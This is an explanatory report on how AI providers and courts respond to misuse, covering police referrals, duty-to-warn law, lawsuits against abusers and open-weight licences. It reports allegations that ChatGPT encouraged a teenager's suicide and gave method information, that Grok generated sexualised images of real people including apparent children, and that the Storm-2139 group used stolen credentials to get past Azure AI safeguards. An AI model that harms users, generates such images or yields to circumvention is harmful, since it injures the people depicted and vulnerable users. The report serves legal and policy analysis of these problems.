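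Scale is another difficulty. A therapist has a limited number of patients, while millions of people talk to a large provider's AI about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles. Lior worried that a broad duty would encourage companies to monitor all of them more closely. It could also encourage companies to avoid monitoring so that they could claim ignorance. She expected courts to reject that defense because the danger is now well known.

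Limiting the duty to cases that a trained reviewer has read would answer some of these objections. It would cover Van Rootselaar's first account, but it might not cover the suicide behind *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that his son's account produced 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. The limited duty would help such families only if it also required the company to review repeated flags.

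The location of the Tumbler Ridge trial could also matter, because *Tarasoff* is a Californian precedent and does not bind a court in British Columbia. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a patient's violent plans despite legal privilege. It looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of serious injury or death, and imminence. The court did not decide whether the psychiatrist had a duty to disclose the plans.

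### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. By comparison, it sent NCMEC an average of more than 60,000 reports a quarter in the first half of the year. The company said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support.

One of those reports, as Rijo described it, concerned a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of telling ChatGPT, in conversations over two months, that he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied only his messages,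 without ChatGPT's replies.

If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, OpenAI should change its practice. The meaning of a sentence such as "yes, tonight" depends on whether the user volunteered it or the model had just proposed the next scene of a story. Investigators and the defence need both sides of the relevant exchange.

Anthropic also reports users to the police. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and a human review team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records listed a felony charge on 30 September under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism, according to *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude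 chat to police* (Constantin, 2026).

This case was easier to judge than Van Rootselaar's appears to have been. According to investigators, the user named a target and mentioned a weapon within two days, so her messages might have met even OpenAI's earlier test for a referral. She later told deputies that she used AI like a "diary". That may be true, and a court can consider it, but a reviewer reading the two messages had no safe way to find out.

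Florida's law, under which she was charged, applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. Her lawyer could argue that someone writing in a private chat does not expect a reader, while prosecutors could answer that the provider's terms warned her that someone might read her messages. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her conversations.

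Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure in more cases than OpenAI's published test describes. Since 10 September, it has allowed Anthropic to share personal data when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". Read literally, this wording could cover a user who plans to burn down an empty warehouse. Users can learn from the policy what Anthropic may disclose, but not when its reviewers will do so.

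### Objections to police referrals

Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and some feel betrayed to learn that a stranger may read what they wrote. When OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, critics recalled that Altman had called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Futurism quoted Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, who compared the practice with the government surveillance Edward Snowden revealed. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, wondered what the practice would mean for lawyers who use AI to sort through evidence.

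Therapists in most American states must or may break confidentiality to prevent violence, so the comparison with therapists supports OpenAI more than its critics suppose. But therapists commonly explain this limit at the first session. A chatbot could show a similar notice in plain words before a user's first conversation and repeat it when the user begins to discuss hurting someone. Lawyers need more protection than a notice, so a provider could offer them a service in which only their own firm can read flagged material, though the provider would then have to trust the firm to act on a real threat.

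A mistaken police report can do more harm than a mistaken ban. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a frightened person who wrote a violent poem, and someone could get hurt. In some countries, the police may also hold someone for weeks or punish a political joke as a threat. Human review reduces mistakes, and the police can check the facts before they arrest anyone, though whether they do depends on the police force. Before a provider sends a user's name to the police, it should ask how that country's police treat suspects and record the answer.

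Fear of being reported may stop some people in distress from asking for help. A teenager who has violent thoughts but no wish to act on them may find it easier to tell ChatGPT than a parent. If the teenager expects a police visit, they may never start the conversation, and ChatGPT won't be able to suggest seeing a doctor. OpenAI treats self-harm differently from threats to other people. To respect users' privacy, it does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

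Providers can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their accounts if a teenager shows signs of acute distress, without giving them access to the conversations. In April, OpenAI announced a similar option for adults, who could name a trusted contact. Relatives can check on a user without involving armed officers or criminal charges. But they are the wrong people to tell if they share the user's plans or if the user is threatening them, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her own family.

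OpenAI publishes its general test but not the "structured criteria" that its staff use to assess risk. Users therefore cannot foresee which conversations will reach the police, and outsiders cannot judge whether the criteria are sensible. Publishing the full criteria would help attackers avoid detection, as it would for bans, but OpenAI could still publish anonymised examples of cases it did and did not report, with the reasons for each decision. An outside auditor could read the full criteria in confidence and report whether staff follow them.

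A provider also has a conflict of interest when the threat is against itself. Suppose Anthropic closes a user's account and the user writes to its support chat, "I hope your office burns down." Anthropic is the possible victim, the only witness and the judge of whether the remark is serious. Its staff might report an angry customer over words they would ignore if the target were a bank. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, the provider can also use a separate exception for disclosures that protect its own rights or property.

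An AI provider's employees have as much right to protection as anyone else, and any business may call the police about a threat. The provider can reduce its conflict of interest in handling threats against its own staff by applying the same written test to every target and having someone outside the threatened team decide. It should also count these referrals separately, so that people could question a gap such as reporting nine in ten threats against itself but only one in ten against strangers.

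### Measuring whether a threshold works

The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether a company reports the right people. Two hundred referrals could be far too few or far too many, depending on how many conversations its staff reviewed and what the police found. Arrest counts are not enough either, because police may arrest someone only for what they wrote, even if they never planned to act on it, and a police visit that persuades someone to accept treatment may prevent a killing without an arrest.

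The most useful data are the outcomes of cases just below the threshold for referral to the police. Suppose a provider rates each reviewed case as high, medium or low risk and normally refers only the high-risk cases. For six months, it also refers the medium-risk cases and asks the police what they found.

| Rating | Cases | Serious threats found | Other people reported for each threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
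| High | 200 | 60 | about 2 |
| Medium | 800 | 16 | 49 |

Police find 76 serious threats in the two groups' 1,000 referrals, or 7.6%, but this average doesn't show the effect of lowering the threshold. With the lower threshold, police find 16 more threats, but the provider also reports 784 more people who posed none, or 49 for each additional threat found. If the police can stop only half of the threats they find, the provider reports 98 such people for each additional attack prevented.

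Reporting a person is worthwhile if

probability of a real threat × harm the police can prevent > probability of a false alarm × harm of a needless report

A medium-risk case has a 2% chance of being real and a 98% chance of leading to a needless report. The lower threshold is therefore justified only if the harm prevented in an average real case is more than 49 times the harm of a needless report. Many people would agree that a school shooting meets this condition if a needless report means a polite visit from the police. They might not agree for a fist fight, or in a country where the police beat suspects.

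In an experiment like this, a provider refers hundreds of people to the police partly to gather data, so it should first try a small random sample and have behavioural experts exclude the weakest cases. It could also ask independent researchers to compare the cases it did not refer with later court records.

A company that wanted outsiders to judge its threshold would publish:

- how many cases its staff reviewed and referred, by country and type of threat
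- what the police did in each case, including when they did nothing, and how any prosecution ended
- how many users committed serious violence after reviewers had cleared them or banned them without a referral
- how long it took to get from the first flag to the report
- how many people whom it had banned for violence came back with another account
- how many referrals concerned threats against the company or its staff

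In a small country, some of these numbers would be low enough to identify a person, so the company could combine several countries or years. It would also need the police to report back, which they may refuse to do during an investigation.

Rijo noted that OpenAI's disclosure for the third quarter of 2026 left out which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, and how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to including any of the missing figures.

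## Lawsuits and prosecutions against malicious users

A provider can close an account, but only a court can order a domain registry to hand over a website, make a fraudster repay a victim, or send someone to prison. In a civil case, the provider or a victim sues and normally has to show that its version of events is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

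### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making illicit content. Some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the end users generated images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used OpenAI's models on Azure to produce thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

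The complaint relies on six legal claims:

- computer fraud, for entering Microsoft's systems without permission
- a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections
- trademark law
- racketeering law, which targets people who run a criminal enterprise together
- trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property
- interference with contracts

Microsoft did not claim breach of contract, although the images violated its terms. The defendants had allegedly entered through other customers' accounts, so unauthorised access was simpler to prove. Microsoft even sued three users who did not appear to have generated anything that broke its rules. It did claim breach of contract in a 2026 case about software certificates, in which the defendants had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts of their own, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime*.

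Microsoft also had to explain why a court in Virginia had jurisdiction over people who lived abroad. It argued that they had copied images to a computer in the state and had chosen web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", which are administered by organisations in Reston, Virginia. As a fallback, it argued that they had used several American companies' services.

A judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company described as instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The first filing helped the company gather information about the people behind the aliases. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it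 dropped its claims against one of them for the same reason. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of the company's legal actions, reports that the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It lists no arrests, convictions or damages in this case, though it mentions arrests and prison sentences in others. The lawsuit therefore seems to have been more effective at shutting down the business than at punishing its owners.

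### Ordinary crimes committed with AI

Prosecutors rarely need a special law for AI, because most criminal laws describe what the offender did to the victim without specifying the tool. Someone who steals customer records and demands money commits unauthorised access and extortion whether or not Claude wrote the ransom note. A prosecutor who has the stolen files and the payment doesn't need the prompt, even if the extortionist would avoid a ban without it.

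*Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (US Department of Justice, 2026) describes a Florida man who pretended to be the online streamer N3ON and his representative. He signed agreements in the streamer's name and sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated recording of his voice. They transferred about $260,000. The man pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which requires the use of AI. Aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years to a federal sentence, which accounts for about half of the 47 months.

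Hacking laws work in much the same way. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a man with no background in computing of creating malicious software. He had used several chatbots to help him write ransomware. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. He had not caused any reported damage with the program.

Penalties for child abuse images are much heavier. In Georgia, a man who had stocked drink machines in schools received 40 years for using AI to turn images of minors into abuse material. He was convicted on 118 counts of sexual exploitation of children, and officials said there were more than 150 victims, according to Croft's *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (2026). In Utah, a man received five years after police found digitally altered abuse images on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County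 Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).

American law is less settled on AI-generated sexual images of children who do not exist. In August 2026, a federal appeals panel held that the constitutional right to free speech protects possessing such images at home (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing the material. A provider may ban a user for the same private images, because the constitutional right limits the government, not companies.

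### Offences aimed at AI

Legislators have added new offences where older laws left gaps, particularly for fake sexual images of adults. These three laws are in force:

| Law | What it punishes | Longest prison term | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic fakes | Two years for images of adults, three for images of children | 19 May 2025 |
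| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to make one | Six months | 6 February 2026 |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | Harming someone by spreading convincing AI fakes of them without consent | Five years | 10 October 2025 |

The American Take It Down Act does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it, while the British law does. The Congressional Research Service counts seven offences in the Act, according to Hoodline's *Columbus Man First to Fall Under New Take It Down Law* (2026). For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published it, that the person depicted had not consented, and that the publication caused or was meant to cause harm. The image must also look real to a reasonable viewer. The Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Free-speech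 advocates fear that people will use such requests to censor lawful material.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 also proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Police could then charge someone who has built such a tool before finding any images. The word "designed" matters because almost any image model could be misused, and without it the offence could make suspects of ordinary artists. Prosecutors do not need this offence when they find the images themselves, since a 1978 law already covers realistic fake abuse images of children.

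Italian law is unusual in allowing longer sentences for crimes committed with AI. Using AI is an aggravating circumstance, which can normally lengthen a sentence by up to a third, if it served as an insidious means, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend themselves, or made the consequences worse. Cloning a daughter's voice to rob her parents would probably qualify, while using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note probably would not. Without those conditions, the law would increase sentences even when the use of AI made no difference to the victim.

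American federal law has no comparable general rule. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in February 2024 that prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous, but judges would impose them within their existing discretion.

### The first Take It Down conviction

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, is believed to be the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He harassed several women with calls, messages and online posts. According to Cole, one woman told police that he had called or texted her and her mother 31 times over nine days, sometimes threatening to sexually assault her. Other messages contained AI-made sexual images of her. He also made sexual images of boys from his community. In all, he posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

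According to The Washington Times (2026), Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes. On 8 September 2026, a judge sentenced him to 15 years. Most of that sentence must be for the older offences, because Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* identifies the forgery charge as the one for images of adults, which carries at most two years. Without the new offence, though, the AI images of the women would have counted mainly as part of the stalking.

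The case also moved slowly, with twenty months between the first charges and the sentence. Local police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025, and after his release he kept harassing his victims. Police charged him again in April, and he posted a $50,000 bond. More women came forward in June, the FBI took over, and he was arrested on federal charges.

### The Grok images of January 2026

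Strahler hid his work on specialist websites, but at the start of 2026 thousands of people made sexual images publicly on X. In late December 2025, the platform had made it easy to edit any posted photo with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users replied to women's photos with requests to undress them or put them in transparent bikinis, and Grok posted the results under the originals. Some of the photos showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

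xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Elon Musk, who controls the company, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X said that it removed such material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. In India, officials said X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts after the government complained.

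The company also changed the product. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the images available for a fee. Less than a week later it announced that Grok on X would stop editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. This probably did more than suspensions could have, because there were so many users and the same edit could be repeated in seconds from another account. However, Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images of people they said had not consented.

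Many of the users had broken xAI's rules without clearly committing a crime. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake image of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside it. Sharing fake intimate images was already a crime in Britain, but the offence of making or requesting them was not yet in force. Ministers brought it into force on 6 February because of the scandal, and it can't apply to anything people did before then.

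Regulators mostly pursued the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, the European Commission opened formal proceedings, and French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris. Investigating one company is easier than finding hundreds of thousands of users, and the company could end the abuse in a day. But under this approach, the users who requested the images risk at most losing their accounts.

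Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her. The company responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring her dispute there. xAI was using a contract meant to restrain users against a victim who had not asked for the images.

### The usage policy as a shield

A provider can also cite its terms to argue that the harm was the user's fault. OpenAI did this in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. Adam's use was not malicious in the ordinary sense, since he had no wish to harm anyone else, but if the defence succeeds, providers could use it in almost any case about misuse.

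OpenAI argued in its November 2025 defence that the death resulted, at least in part, from Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It said he had broken several of its terms, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The terms also told users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

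The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI had designed it to work. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody ended the conversations or alerted his parents. It also alleges that OpenAI loosened its instructions on suicide before releasing the model he used.

OpenAI's answer only listed the defences it would have to prove. A ruling in a similar case gives families some support. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge did not decide whether a user's breach of the terms protects a provider. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

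California law limits how much OpenAI's terms of use can protect it. A manufacturer that blames misuse generally has to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's written ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that the company expected some people to try it. The contract may also be unenforceable, because minors can generally cancel their agreements. OpenAI's strongest argument is therefore about causation, which does not depend on the terms. If the warnings were clear and Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards, a jury could find that he, or his illness, was partly responsible.

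The terms matter even less when the person suing never accepted them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A state enforcing its own law isn't bound by a user's promises. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI makes a similar argument about duty in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

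Under contract law, a provider that keeps tolerating breaches of a rule can lose the right to complain about them. OpenAI's terms try to prevent this by stating that a failure to enforce them is not a waiver. That clause is reasonable when OpenAI wants to ban a spammer it previously overlooked, but much less so when the company has flagged hundreds of a user's messages, done nothing, and then cites the rule against the parents after the user's death.

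A provider's code of conduct is a better defense in a case like Storm-2139. Suppose a celebrity whose image the group had abused sued Microsoft. Microsoft could show that the group had stolen credentials and bypassed its filters, and that it had gone to court to stop them. Its ban on such images would be part of a real effort to prevent them. A court could ask every provider what it did about the violations it saw, or would have seen with reasonable care. A provider would get credit for enforcing its rule, even if it failed to stop a determined offender, but not for merely publishing the rule.

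### Foreign offenders, cost and delay

Courts have trouble reaching people who hide or live abroad. Microsoft located its named defendants in four countries, of which only Britain has a working extradition treaty with the United States. An American court can order someone in Iran to pay damages, but Microsoft is unlikely to collect them. Local authorities sometimes prosecute instead. Microsoft seized domains from a phishing business called Fake ONNX in November 2024, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. In another phishing case, people were arrested in Nigeria three months after a seizure.

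Finding a domestic offender can be difficult too. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty*, so no single provider would have seen everything he did. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that experts warn such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. Reports from Strahler's victims started the investigation, and his calls and texts to them made it easier. Someone who posts fakes anonymously and never contacts the victim leaves investigators much less evidence.

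Who can sue depends on cost. Microsoft has a Digital Crimes Unit and can spend more on a lawsuit than it will recover, because shutting down a criminal service protects its business. A pensioner who loses $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam would spend more than that on a lawyer just to identify the caller. A prosecution costs the victim nothing, but the police may not have time to investigate a loss of that size.

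The evidence that court cases deter other offenders is thin. Microsoft described its lawsuit as a "powerful deterrent" because members of Storm-2139 began blaming one another in their chat channels and in emails to its lawyers. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. These reactions show that the case worried them, but not that they or anyone else stopped. Microsoft has stronger evidence from an earlier case against a group that sold fraudulent accounts, in which it says seizing the infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But that drop came from taking away the group's tools, which can reduce abuse without deterring anyone.

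*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined five years of data on websites that sell attacks to knock other people's computers offline. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Closing individual sites reduced attacks briefly, and an FBI operation that combined closures with arrests cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks. Sellers of illicit AI access also rely on websites and repeat customers, so a provider with a limited legal budget would probably prevent more harm by seizing many of their sites at once than by pursuing one defendant to judgment.

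## Open-weight models, resold access and cooperation between companies

Courts can seize a website that sells access to AI but cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no account to close and doesn't see what they ask. Illicit resellers cause a similar problem for models hosted on a provider's servers, because the provider sees the reseller's accounts but not its customers. In both cases, any consequences depend largely on other companies, such as model-hosting sites and payment processors, and on what providers tell one another.

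### What the licences restrict

The developer of an open-weight model can put its rules of use in the licence or publish them separately. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules for five well-known families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five forbid breaking the law, harming people or infringing their rights, and deceiving others. They differ in what else they restrict and in how the developer may respond to violations.

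| Model | Where the rules are | What else they cover | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | A use policy within Meta's licence | Hiding known dangers from end users; working with tools built for unlawful content | Termination |
| Gemma, before version 4 | A use policy within Google's terms | Sexually explicit content | Restricted use or termination |
| DeepSeek | An attachment to the company's own licence | Military use, automated decisions, discrimination, exploitation, personal data | Restricted use |
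| Qwen | A separate policy alongside a standard open-source licence | High-risk uses, platform abuse, protection of minors | Warnings, removal and other steps |
| Stable Diffusion | A Responsible AI License | Medical and legal uses, automated decisions, discrimination, exploitation, personal data | Restricted use |

Terms also vary within a model family. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use. Chae and colleagues found that DeepSeek's smaller distilled models are also subject to the terms of their original base models, so a version built on Llama is also subject to Meta's rules.

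In April 2026, Google dropped its restrictions on the use of its newest open models. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that they would be the first in the Gemma family under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". People had already downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times, and the earlier versions keep their old terms. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with Gemma 4 therefore breaks the law but doesn't breach Google's terms, as they would with Gemma 3.

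Apache 2.0 gives everyone a broad right to use, change and share a model. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues argued that the licence often overrides such a policy. Qwen's model cards, the information sheets that accompany the files, do not mention the policy. A developer cannot easily fix this by adding a ban on weapons work to an open-source licence, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of activity.

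Usage restrictions are uncommon among popular models. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Of these, 106 had a usage policy and 307 used permissive licences such as Apache and MIT.

### What ending a licence achieves

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, Meta may end the licence over any breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the older Gemma models, impose the same duty and extend it to modified versions. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could restrict a copy running on its own cloud, but the terms do not describe any way to disable a copy on a disconnected laptop, which would keep working after termination.

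The developer also has to learn of the breach. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations. Google requires anyone who passes on an older Gemma model to include the restrictions in their own agreement and notify the recipient. If people modify and repost the model several times, those who followed Google's terms may not know the person who misuses it.

Losing a model licence is a serious threat to an established business. Suppose a start-up sells a debt-collection chatbot built on Llama 4, and the chatbot sends debtors illegal threats. The start-up has customers, investors and a known address, so if Meta ended its licence, it would have to withdraw the product or risk a lawsuit. An extortionist who had downloaded the same model would ignore a termination letter, and Meta might not know where to send one.

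Meta might not win a lawsuit even against a user it could find. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and a model's weights are numbers produced by automated training. No court has settled whether copyright protects them. A developer could rely on contract law instead, but would have to show that the user had agreed to the terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that a website had merely linked to. A developer could more easily enforce a licence against someone who clicked "accept" before downloading the model than against someone who got the file from a friend.

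In November 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but the researchers already had the model and had published a paper about their version.

Chae and colleagues proposed rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, with the usage policy attached, and having people acknowledge the rules before they download a model. That would make it easier to prove that a user had agreed to the rules, but not to identify an anonymous user, so they also wanted hosting sites to accept reports of misuse and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

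### What developers and hosts can do

A developer loses most of its control over an open-weight model when it releases it, so it has to prevent as much harm as it can beforehand. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and most models adapted to produce it, derive from open-source models.

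Developers can remove known abuse images from their training data by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from files. This lets a company look for an image without keeping a copy of it. Kale and colleagues warned that removing these images may not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Using harmless substitutes, they trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still generate blond people in glasses. One precaution is therefore to leave pornography out of the training data as well.

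Developers cannot directly test whether the precautions worked, because generating abuse images is illegal in the United States even for a safety test. Some test substitutes instead, and others avoid testing. Kale and colleagues asked lawmakers to let vetted institutions assess models securely and to require developers to disclose whether they had filtered their data.

The requests to companies that host or offer models include these:

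- Check uploads against lists of models known to have been built for abuse.
- Look for other signs of a prohibited model, such as its description, and employ enough staff to handle the volume.
- Share information about offenders' behaviour with trusted organisations.
- Agree with other hosts on consistent rules for finding and removing harmful models.

The lists are useful but catch only exact copies, so they can miss a slightly altered model. Kale and colleagues also noted that Hugging Face and similar sites generally prohibit models that can produce abuse images, but that enforcement varies.

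Companies need consistent rules because users can move banned models from one site to another. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, which many people had used to make sexual images without consent. Users then moved the banned models to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media counted more than 5,000 of them that July. The ban still made the models harder to find by chance, which may deter a curious teenager more than a determined harasser.

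### Clouds, app stores and payment firms

Many people who use open-weight models rent computing power from cloud companies, which can suspend their accounts. Cloud companies also pass on developers' rules. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, lists the licence and usage policy for each model on its platform and makes customers responsible for following them. ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* describes a similar arrangement at Amazon Bedrock, where each developer's policy becomes part of the customer's agreement with Amazon. The developer can change its policy without waiting for Amazon to revise that agreement.

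A company that uses one Bedrock account to run Claude for customer service and Llama for marketing has to follow Anthropic's rules for Claude, Meta's for Llama and Amazon's for both. If the marketing team generates fake reviews, it breaches Meta's policy, and Amazon can cut off access even though Meta has never dealt with the company. But a cloud provider that only rents out servers may not know which model a customer has installed, and would have to inspect the customer's private work to find out.

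App stores can control access to AI tools for people who would never install a model themselves. In 2024, Apple removed several apps that advertised the ability to "undress" people in photos, after 404 Media alerted the company to them. Kale and colleagues noted that simple text searches can find such apps, so stores have little excuse for waiting until a journalist reports them. They wanted regulators to examine how app stores, search engines and model hosts prevent the distribution of these products.

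Payment firms can influence all these businesses by refusing to process their payments. Civitai's card processor cut it off in the same month that Civitai banned models of real people. This pressure works quickly but can be indiscriminate. In July 2025, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid large numbers of adult games under pressure from payment companies, and some of the affected developers had done nothing illegal. A processor that acts against AI services should therefore name the prohibited conduct and give the business a chance to stop it before cutting off payments.

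None of these companies can block someone who already has a model and the hardware to run it. Police can still find that person through the victim, the money or the images. Britain's proposed offence of possessing a tool designed to make child abuse images would also let police act against someone for having such a model.

### Resold access

An illicit reseller steals accounts or opens them under false names, then charges other people to use them. Storm-2139, for example, sold access through stolen credentials. Companies such as Amazon also resell access, but with the developer's permission and under contracts with their customers.

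Resale makes monitoring much less effective. Suppose a reseller runs 500 accounts for 20,000 customers and spreads each customer's requests across all of them. A reviewer who opens one account might find part of a school essay, a recipe and a fragment of malicious code. The provider cannot infer one person's intentions from several weeks of activity, because the account mixes requests from many people. When the provider closes the account, the reseller moves its customers to another.

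The networks can be much larger than this. In February 2026, Anthropic described one that had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The provider needs to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or patterns of traffic, and close them all at once. Identity checks and court orders can help too. Some of the network's customers may not know that they are buying stolen access, so the provider should not assume that all of them are criminals.

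Attackers now use both open models and resold access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The hacking tools were originally intended for security testers.

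The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without the tools, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Established security practices would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders notice them, though the agency warned that future versions might be harder to detect.

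Martin's report does not give separate figures for open models and resold access. The difference matters because a provider can close a reseller's accounts but can do nothing about a model on the attacker's own machine. The security measures the NCSC recommends work against both. For example, a hospital that fixes a known flaw is safer whether the attacker used a stolen Claude account or a downloaded model.

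### What companies share

Companies can cooperate by sharing technical findings, detection tools or information about particular users. Only sharing information about users directly puts an individual's account at risk.

| Scheme | What companies share | Who may see it | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies that signed | Tests its own models and improves their safeguards |
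| Lantern | Signals linked to child abuse, such as email addresses, usernames and hashes | Companies admitted to the programme | Investigates its own users under its own rules |
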